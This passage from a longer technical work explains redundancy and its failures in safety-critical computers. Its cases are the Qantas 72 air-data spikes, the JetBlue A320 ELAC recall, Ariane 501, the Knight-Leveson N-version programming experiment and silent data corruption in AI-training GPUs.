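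Clark (2012), in *SpaceX, NASA scrutinize anomalies from cargo flight*, reported that suspected radiation hits also shut down a GPS unit, a propulsion computer and a network switch, and that controllers restored all of them. Familiarity with such hits made them much quicker to deal with. Similar hits to Dragon's input and output units had required long explanations on a flight earlier that year, but in October, Muratore said, resetting the units took a discussion of about five minutes.

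Dragon was less able than Orion to continue with fewer computers. Near the station, two units had to agree on critical actions, a rule that Muratore said was unrelated to radiation. The rule protects against a pair that agrees on a wrong command, which Orion's priority table would let through, but it also means that one working pair is not enough. AmericaSpace found it unclear what would have happened if the last two units had disagreed. Because each unit checked itself, a fault would more likely have silenced one of them, leaving Dragon with one unit when the rule required two.

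The capsule could be controlled without its main computers because its input and output units had their own processors and accepted commands directly from the station or the ground. This fallback depends on radio contact. Muratore said that SpaceX might change its procedures or software to make synchronization faster, but he saw no requirement to do so.

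## Faults that passed the checks: Qantas 72 and the A320 of 2025

Airliners also use self-checking pairs, which compare two calculations but cannot detect errors in their inputs. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down, although the other two units were working normally.

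Each unit supplies airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the A330's computers lower the nose automatically when they detect a dangerous value.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), puts the start of the fault at 12:40:26 local time, with the aircraft at 37,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew began to hear stall and overspeed warnings. At 12:42:27, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he could begin climbing back to cruising height. The aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, milder upset at 12:45:08. The crew landed at Learmonth,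 in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first upset.

The upsets injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. They and the people standing suffered more and worse injuries than those wearing belts.

### How two spikes passed the filter

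The A330's three primary flight computers each received readings from all three air data units. For most quantities, they used the middle of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot move far from the correct one. They treated angle of attack differently because of where its sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value would then be wrong too.

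Airbus had met a problem of this kind in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which used the same system. Sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the filter to use the average of readings 1 and 2, with reading 3 only for comparison. The new filter had three main rules:

- The computer compared the readings 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
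- If reading 1 or 2 crossed the threshold even briefly, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer took the average of the current readings 1 and 2. For this one sample, it neither compared them with reading 3 nor limited how fast the value could change.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computer had to take a fresh one at that point. The table shows how the filter behaved during the first upset, using the angles from Airbus's later simulation. It is based on the assumptions that unit 3 agreed with unit 2 and that the first spike lasted 0.2 seconds.

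| Time after first spike begins | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Computer's action | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages readings 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Holds the last good value and starts timing the deviation | 2.3° |
| 0.2 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Stops timing but keeps holding the old value | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Averages readings 1 and 2 without a comparison | 26° |
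| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Continues to average readings 1 and 2 | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Lets the value fall at a limited rate | Falls from 26° to 2.3° |

The false value of 26 degrees is simply (50.6 + 2.3) / 2. The middle of the three readings was 2.3 degrees throughout.

The same spikes would have been harmless with different timing. A second spike that began and ended within the 1.2 seconds would have had no effect, and one that began at two seconds would have started a new holding period. A spike longer than a second would have led the computer to reject unit 1 and use the average of the other two, so the aircraft would have been safer if unit 1 had failed completely.

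The 26-degree value triggered two protective functions. Stall protection moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft, by four degrees. Another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added six degrees. The ten-degree total matches the recorded elevator movement. The two functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The second upset required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holding periods, and this time his sidestick had no effect on pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

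Airbus's safety assessment had included a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only way it found for false angles to cause one was for two units to fail together. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen only a very small number on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes that the unit marked as valid.

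The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours, which gives a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The design met the regulations, which allowed up to 10⁻⁷ for a failure of this severity. Airbus had a stricter target of less than 10⁻⁹. One event is too few to measure a rate, but if the true rate had been 10⁻⁹, the chance of seeing at least one case in 28 million hours would have been about 3%.

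### Command and monitor channels

Each A330 flight computer contained two channels with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculated how far to move surfaces such as the elevators and sent the signals to move them. The monitor channel repeated the calculation and checked the command channel's results against its own. Different teams wrote the two channels' software from the same specification.

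The two channels ran on unsynchronised clocks, unlike the paired processors on Orion, which ran in step. Airbus chose this so that the channels would sample the sensors at slightly different times, which made the comparison more robust. The monitor therefore reacted only if their results differed by more than a threshold for a set time. If the monitor detected that the elevators were not in their expected position, the computer handed control of them to the next computer in line. If the channels disagreed about the commands for longer, the whole computer shut down.

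These checks did not stop the first upset because the filter's weakness was in the design that both channels followed. The channels sampled the false angle at slightly different times, so they briefly calculated different elevator positions, and the checks responded to that difference. About two seconds into the upset, control of the elevators passed from computer 1 to computer 2. Computer 3 took over the calculation of commands, but its own channels also produced different results, and it shut down.

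After the crew restarted computer 3, much the same thing happened to computers 2 and 3 in the second upset. The system could then no longer run its normal control mode, so it switched to a simpler one without the stall protection, and this switch limited the elevator movement. Later tests found no fault in the computers that could explain either upset, so the checks had removed healthy computers from their roles while the false data kept arriving.

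The autopilot's check worked better. The command channel used the middle of the three units' values, while the monitor channel used unit 1 alone. When unit 1 went wrong, their results differed and the autopilot disconnected almost immediately, but the flight computers kept using unit 1.

The unit also checked itself. It marked its inertial data, such as pitch and roll, as invalid, and the crew received a fault message about it. It still marked most of its air data, including the spikes, as valid. The crew saw no air data fault message until 13:13, half an hour after the upsets, and that message came from unit 3.

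### What the recorders held

The flight data recorder stored about 1,100 quantities, including most of the air data only once a second. This was far short of a full log, but it was enough to rule out pilot input and turbulence as causes. The elevators had moved before the captain used his sidestick, and the recorded accelerations had none of the rapid scatter that turbulence produces. The recorder also showed the angle of attack from unit 1 jumping to 50.625 degrees just before each upset, while the angle from unit 2 stayed normal.

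A second recorder, which the airline used for routine monitoring, stored about 250 quantities. When unit 1 marked a value as invalid, the main recorder switched to another unit for most quantities, but the second recorder usually kept storing unit 1's value. It therefore took both recordings to work out how unit 1 had marked its data. Spikes in the inertial data appeared only on the second recorder, so unit 1 must have marked most of that data as invalid. Spikes in the air data appeared on both, so it must have marked most of those as valid.

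The sizes of the spikes gave another clue. The recorded angles of attack jumped to only three false values, 50.625, 16.875 and 5.625 degrees. The unit sent each measurement as a 32-bit word, with a label identifying the quantity and a field for the number. The same bit stood for 32,768 feet in an altitude word and 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack word, and each bit below it was worth half as much as the one before. The aircraft's altitude at the first spike was

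37,000 = 32,768 + 4,096 + 136 feet.

Since 4,096 is one-eighth of 32,768, the corresponding bit in an angle-of-attack word is worth 45 / 8 = 5.625 degrees. The two bits add up to 50.625 degrees, exactly the false value. The remaining 136 feet falls in bits too small for the recorder to store for angle of attack. When the first spike of 16.875 degrees appeared, the aircraft had descended to 12,492 feet, or 8,192 + 4,096 + 204. The two larger bits are worth 11.25 and 5.625 degrees, which add up to 16.875.

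The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. Spikes in the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) supported this, because 88% of them matched the altitude at the time. However, later spikes of 16.875 degrees did not match the altitude, perhaps because the unit was repeating a stored value.

Each word also carried a parity bit, but the unit added it only after its processor had combined the label and number, so a mislabelled word still had correct parity.

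The recorders could not show the two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Unit 1 sent its angle of attack 16 times a second, but the main recorder kept only one of those values each second. It did not store the angle from unit 3 or the flight computers' pitch commands. Airbus fed pairs of spikes into a simulation and varied the length of the second spike until the simulated elevator movement matched the recorded movement. The best match was a false value that lasted for about 400 milliseconds after the holding period. This is good evidence that such spikes caused the upset, but their exact timing was inferred from the simulation.

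Unit 1's memory contained no fault messages from the flight, and the unit had stopped storing even its hourly temperature records when the fault began. Units 2 and 3 had recorded problems with the data they received from unit 1. Without records from those units and other equipment, investigators might have concluded that nothing had happened.

### The search for a cause

Unit 1 worked normally after being switched off and on again. Engineers tested it for sensitivity to heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and checked the aircraft's wiring, but found nothing that explained the false data.

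The same unit on the same aircraft had failed in the same way in September 2006. Tests found no fault then either, and the aircraft returned to service. A third case followed in December 2008, in a different unit on another Qantas A330. All three happened off Western Australia, where there is a naval radio station near Learmonth. World of Aviation (2009) reported that investigators had flown around the station to test whether its signals could be responsible.

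The ATSB eventually judged radio interference, a software mistake, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature and vibration all to be unlikely causes. The remaining possibility was that a particle had struck one of the unit's chips, causing a single-event upset or a similar effect, but the ATSB had too little evidence to confirm this or rule it out. Doing so would probably have required a record of what was happening inside the processor when the fault began.

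The manufacturer had built over 8,000 of these units, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why two of the three known failures occurred in the same one. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any two of the three failures occurring in the same unit would have been about 3 / 8,000, or one in 2,700. This supports the ATSB's view that a rare trigger had affected units with a slight hardware weakness.

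Airbus could fix the filter without knowing what had triggered the fault. It first gave crews a procedure for shutting down a unit that behaved this way. In the December 2008 case, the crew switched off the air data part of the unit 28 seconds after the failure began, and no upset followed. Airbus then redesigned the filter, and the unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, improved the self-test.

### JetBlue flight 1230

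On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa, where 15 people went to hospital, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

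The investigation centred on two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. Airbus kept as much as it could of the A320's architecture when it designed the A330's flight controls, so the ELACs presumably divide the work in much the same way as the A330's computers. One channel commands the elevators, the other repeats the calculation, and another computer takes over if the two keep disagreeing.

JetBlue's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists a "pitch fault" message for ELAC 2. On the A330, this type of message meant that a monitor channel had detected that the elevators were in the wrong position. If it means the same on the A320, the monitor in ELAC 2 detected the problem, but too late to prevent the upset.

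That would fit *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. Based on early information from the US authorities, it reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". The notice does not establish whether a fault in ELAC 2 caused both the pitch-down and the switchover, or whether the switchover contributed to the pitch-down.

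As on Qantas 72, flight recorder data helped narrow the search. JetBlue's technical staff used it to identify ELAC 2 as the cause, and the airline replaced the computer. The autopilot had stayed on throughout, so its checks had apparently found nothing serious enough to disconnect it.

### The L104 recall

On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines that ELAC B computers running software version L104 were vulnerable when exposed to solar flares. In the worst case, according to the warning quoted by AeroInside, the elevators could move without a command and put more load on the aircraft than its structure could withstand.

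The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. It allowed only up to three flights without passengers, to move an aircraft to where the work could be done. The FAA issued its own emergency order the same day. For most aircraft, the remedy was to return to an earlier software version, L103+. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

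Changing the software can solve a radiation problem because software affects what happens after a bit flips. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, gives an example from the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which he helped write. The program kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. The number 40 would be stored twice as 00101000 and once as 11010111. As in Orion's triplicated memory, two good copies can correct the third. The inverted copy also lets the program detect a fault that sets all three copies to zero, because the first two would read 0 but the third, inverted back, would read 255.

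Airliners typically have error-correcting memory as well, but as on the Shuttle, it does not cover the processor's own registers, Daniels notes.

### What is known about the cause

Airbus concluded that L104 was vulnerable, and regulators acted on that conclusion. It is less certain that the vulnerability caused the JetBlue upset. In its preliminary findings, the NTSB calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor" and attributes this concern to an assessment by Airbus. A warning about what radiation could do to an ELAC also does not show that a particle struck the one on the JetBlue aircraft.

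The type of radiation is also open to dispute. Airbus named solar flares, whereas Daniels refers more broadly to cosmic rays and neutrons, which reach aircraft even when the Sun is quiet. Removing the L104 software dealt with both possibilities. Airlines could have reduced the risk by avoiding solar storms if only flares were dangerous, but every flight with L104 carried some risk if ordinary cosmic radiation was enough.

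It is also not publicly clear what was wrong with L104. In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Daniels (2025) guessed that the new version had added functions without protecting the data they needed. In his later article, he suspected that the other channels did not cross-check these functions and that the program did not keep triple copies of critical data. He stressed that outsiders could "only guess". In the mailing-list discussion, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin also reported that Thales, which makes the ELAC, had apparently told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

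Daniels's explanation is plausible. A monitor channel should catch a flipped bit in one channel, so a pitch-down lasting several seconds suggests that something got past the comparison or delayed it. But a faulty switchover or a monitor that waited too long before reacting could look similar.

He also argues that an upset so soon after the release of L104 suggests that particle strikes are relatively common and that most designs cope with them. The size of the fleet weakens this argument. If 6,000 aircraft each flew ten hours a day, they would log 60,000 flight hours daily, so a failure that happened once in a million hours would occur about every 17 days across the fleet. An early upset could therefore come from an event that most aircraft would never experience.

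Counting the strikes could provide better evidence. The A380 landing gear software recorded the number of corrupted values in non-volatile memory, and Daniels would like to know what those counters show. A similar counter in the ELAC would help, although it could count only errors the software detected.

The NTSB's investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Specialists had examined the aircraft's ELACs at Thales in France with NTSB investigators present, and other components had gone to their manufacturers for tests and possible data recovery. The flight recorder could link the pitch-down to ELAC 2, but flight recorders store samples of an aircraft's behaviour, not every bit in its computers. If a particle did flip a bit and a restart cleared it, investigators may find that the computer works perfectly, as investigators did with the air data unit from Qantas 72.

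## Identical programs fail together: Ariane 501 and the Knight-Leveson experiment

The A330's command and monitor channels shared a weak filter because two teams had programmed the same design. Replicas that run the same program share every mistake in it. A shared mistake destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996.

The rocket measured its attitude and motion with two inertial reference units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer was supposed to switch to the backup if the active unit failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why the backup did not help.

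Each unit calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it from a 64-bit value to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On the older Ariane 4, which used practically the same units, the number always stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit in the backup unit and the conversion failed. The program treated the failure as an exception and shut the processor down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

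The main computer now had no backup to switch to. The active unit was sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and began to break up, and its self-destruct system destroyed it as designed.

The calculation that failed had no use in flight. It helped align the unit before lift-off and continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers left it in so that the two rockets could share software. On this flight, the calculation would have stopped about ten seconds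 after the failure.

The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they believed the values could not get too large. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real units.

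### Why shutting down seemed reasonable

The engineers had designed the shutdown for random hardware faults. If a component breaks in one unit, that unit's data may be wrong, but the other unit is almost certainly still working, so the faulty one should stop sending data, as Orion's modules do. An Ariane unit could not restart in flight because its attitude was too hard to recalculate, but this did not matter as long as the other unit kept working.

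If the program contains a mistake, the twin is not a safe backup. It runs the same code on nearly the same measurements, so an exception in one unit suggests that the other is about to have one too. The board remarks that the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". A third identical unit and a majority vote would not have saved the rocket, because the third unit would have shut down as well.

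The board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data, and that an exception should, where possible, stop only the task in which it occurs. The second recommendation is easier to defend, because stopping the alignment task would have done no harm in flight. Under the first, a unit with a broken gyroscope might send data as misleading as the diagnostic pattern, so it should keep transmitting only if no healthy unit can take over.

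The rocket could transmit failure details only from the unit that failed first. To learn what had happened in the active unit, investigators had to recover it from mangrove swamp and savanna and read its memory. They then simulated the flight using its actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Unlike a transient hardware fault, a mistake in a program usually causes the same failure whenever the program receives the same inputs.

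### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Even a small share of common-mode failures can cancel most of the benefit of voting. Suppose that each of three replicas fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ during a mission. If they fail independently, the two-out-of-three formula gives the vote a failure probability of

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 1% of each replica's failures have a cause that affects all three. This cause occurs with probability 10⁻⁶ and always defeats the vote. The remaining failures are still independent, so the total is about

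10⁻⁶ + 3 × (9.9 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻⁶.

The vote now fails about 34 times as often as it would without the shared cause. Making the independent failures ten times rarer would reduce the total by less than 3%. Adding replicas would not help much either, because the total cannot fall below 10⁻⁶.

The shared cause contributes as much as all the independent failures together when it accounts for a fraction 3p of each replica's failures, which is 0.03% here. This threshold falls as the replicas get more reliable, so common-mode failures matter most in the most reliable equipment. For mistakes in a program that all the replicas run, the shared fraction is close to 100%.

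### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and put the programs' outputs to a vote. Algirdas Avižienis, one of the engineers behind the experimental STAR computer, proposed this with a colleague, Chen, in 1977 and called it N-version programming. He conjectured that programmers working independently would be unlikely to make mistakes that caused similar errors at the same time. Some engineers went further and calculated reliability as if the programs failed independently.

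In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to examine simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

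Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a separate program that had undergone several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 intermediate and final results differed. The programs were good, as six never failed and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. To estimate how many such coincidences to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that no program would fail on an input and the probability that exactly one would. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. With the published failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million, roughly a tenth of the number observed.

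If the programs failed independently, the count would average 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that average, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. Another mistake involved three points on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

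Voting still helped. The published counts make it possible to work out how often an average trio of these programs would have lost its majority:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Average trio, as observed | 37 |
| Average trio, if programs failed independently | 1 |

An average trio was therefore about 19 times as reliable as an average program, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. Reliability also varied widely, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

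### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they quote the objections at length but choose which passages to include.

One objection was based on a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. In their own experiment, quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, had caused such failures. The UCLA team had published no failure rates and had not tested for independence.

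The critics also considered the programming process too casual. The students had no prescribed method, and Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not be enough for such software, but noted that the students had also tested their own programs. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson admitted that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult.

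Better testing might still remove many shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another set of 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% showed any correlation. Most of these seven faults were trivial and easy to find by proper testing, and the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. This gives the critics some support, but a study that Knight and Leveson cite found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

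The critics' specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the interceptor task, and they argued that a larger problem leaves more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that much of the extra length told programmers which algorithms to use, which leaves less room. That seems right, and it is a problem for the technique, because programs need to calculate the same quantities in the same order for their intermediate results to be compared, and this makes them more alike.

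Joseph's better point was about what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system had not delivered a result. The right definition depends on what the system can do next. Swedish railways used two different programs to control signals and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, so detection was enough to stop the trains. Detection is not enough for a rocket in flight, which has no safe way to stop.

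A NASA-led group repeated the test with 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently, according to Knight and Leveson. Kelly co-wrote the paper that reported this work, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and they never concluded that N-version programming was useless.

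### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. For one particular input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the probability is the average of θ², and the average of a square is

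average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the value under independence. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that 10% of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%, the hard inputs. An average program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.001² = 0.000001 expected if their failures were independent. When the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

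Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a critical system might need for its majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs. They assumed a distribution of difficulty in which an average program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but with their distribution it took 17. That figure is only an illustration, because they had little data from which to estimate real difficulty. On any input where more than half of programmers go wrong, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail, just as adding computers does when each has a reliability below 0.5.

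### Choosing different methods on purpose

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with one method may be easier with another. The probability that a program written with method A and one written with method B both fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

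Suppose that the hard inputs in the previous example come in two kinds, with these failure probabilities:

| | First kind (0.5% of inputs) | Second kind (0.5% of inputs) | All other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Method B | 5% | 15% | 0 |

Either method still produces programs that fail with an average probability of 0.001. Two programs written with method A fail together with probability 0.005 × (0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.000125. For one program from each method, the probability is 0.005 × (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.15) = 0.000075, which is 40% lower but still 75 times the probability for independent failures. The covariance is negative only if the methods' weak points differ much more than this.

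Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to data from the Knight-Leveson experiment. They found a negative correlation only in a rather contrived experiment where researchers had inserted errors. Choosing a different method can also make the system less reliable if it produces much worse programs. The case for deliberate diversity therefore holds on average, but an engineer cannot use it to claim that two programs, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³, make a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

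Testing the finished system would show whether it is reliable enough, if there were enough time. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must complete about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. By the same rule, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or over 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that program versions fail independently in systems this reliable.

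### Different programs and processors in flight

Airbus used different software in the flight computers within each A320 and A330, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided not to do this for its 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that separate teams would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing instead used different types of processor, which protects against a design mistake in one type of chip. It may also protect against a mistake in a compiler, the program that translates source code into a processor's instructions, because each type needs its own translation. It cannot protect against a mistake in the source code. For an aircraft, Boeing's choice is at least as defensible as Airbus's, since a misunderstanding in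 the requirements would affect every version of the software anyway.

The Shuttle and Orion both combined identical replicas with a separately programmed backup. Bit-for-bit comparison is limited to the replicas because it would be impractical between different programs. The backup's program can be simpler because it only has to bring the crew home. The weakness is that someone or something has to decide whether to switch to the backup, as Young did on STS-9.

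There is little public evidence on how much such diversity has helped. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a safety-critical system with diverse programs, but manufacturers had published few data. In one industrial-style experiment, a second program masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Besides writing the second program, engineers have to remove ambiguities from the specification that would make correct programs disagree, and they have to design and test the comparison. Writing the programs now takes little work, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models can produce them, although models can share errors too.

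The connection between different programs can also fail by itself, and this stopped the Shuttle's first launch attempt on 10 April 1981. The backup computer had to follow the primary computers' exchanges with the sensors to be ready to take over. About 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, it could not synchronize with the primary computers.

By the usual account, the defect was in the primary software's start-up. The first primary computer switched on set the timing for the others, and there was about a 1 in 67 chance that part of its work would start one cycle out of step with the rest. The other three copied its timing, so all four agreed and comparing them showed no fault. Only the backup, which ran a separately written program, detected the discrepancy, and it rejected the data. Without a backup to synchronize, the defect might well have gone unnoticed. Engineers restarted the primary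 computers, which then had the correct timing, and Columbia launched two days later.

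## AI chips that miscalculate: silent corruption and checksums

The fault in Ariane 5 was in the program, which its processors ran correctly. A processor can also miscalculate while running a correct program, for only a few inputs and without raising an alarm. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It is rare in any one chip, but companies now train AI models on tens of thousands of chips at once, so some of those chips are probably faulty.

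Suppose one transistor in an adder is slightly slow. To add 1 to the binary number 0111, the adder has to carry a one through three positions into the fourth. If the last carry arrives too late, the result is 0000 instead of 1000. Adding 1 to 0110 needs no carry, so the same adder gets it right. It may also get 0111 + 1 right when the chip is cooler or runs at a lower clock speed.

A factory test can try only a tiny sample of inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, and a tester that tried a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to test them all at a single temperature and voltage. Error-correcting memory does not detect these errors either. When a chip adds two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong sum with valid check bits.

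### How many chips are faulty

Google and Meta described the problem in ordinary server processors in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) reported a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) described tests on hundreds of thousands of machines at Meta, which found hundreds of processors with faults that their own error reporting had missed.

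Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how one of the company's processors was faulty and caused rows to go missing from a database. As engineers usually retell the case, one core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156, but got 1.1 to the power of 52 right. The program used the result as a file size, so it skipped files that seemed to be empty.

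More recent figures cover AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 unscreened GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones.

Engineers disagree about where the faults come from. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, at least partly blame manufacturing tests, which they say miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry's target allows. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, put more weight on ageing. They studied faulty GPUs at ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment. Another 40% appeared after about a year of use. Once a GPU began to miscalculate,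 its error rate usually rose.

Both explanations could be right, since a small defect may need months of heavy use to become harmful. But if ageing plays a large part, operators will have to keep testing chips in service even if factory tests improve. Meta's maintenance tests cover all its machines every 45 to 60 days, and a second set, run alongside normal work, covers them in days.

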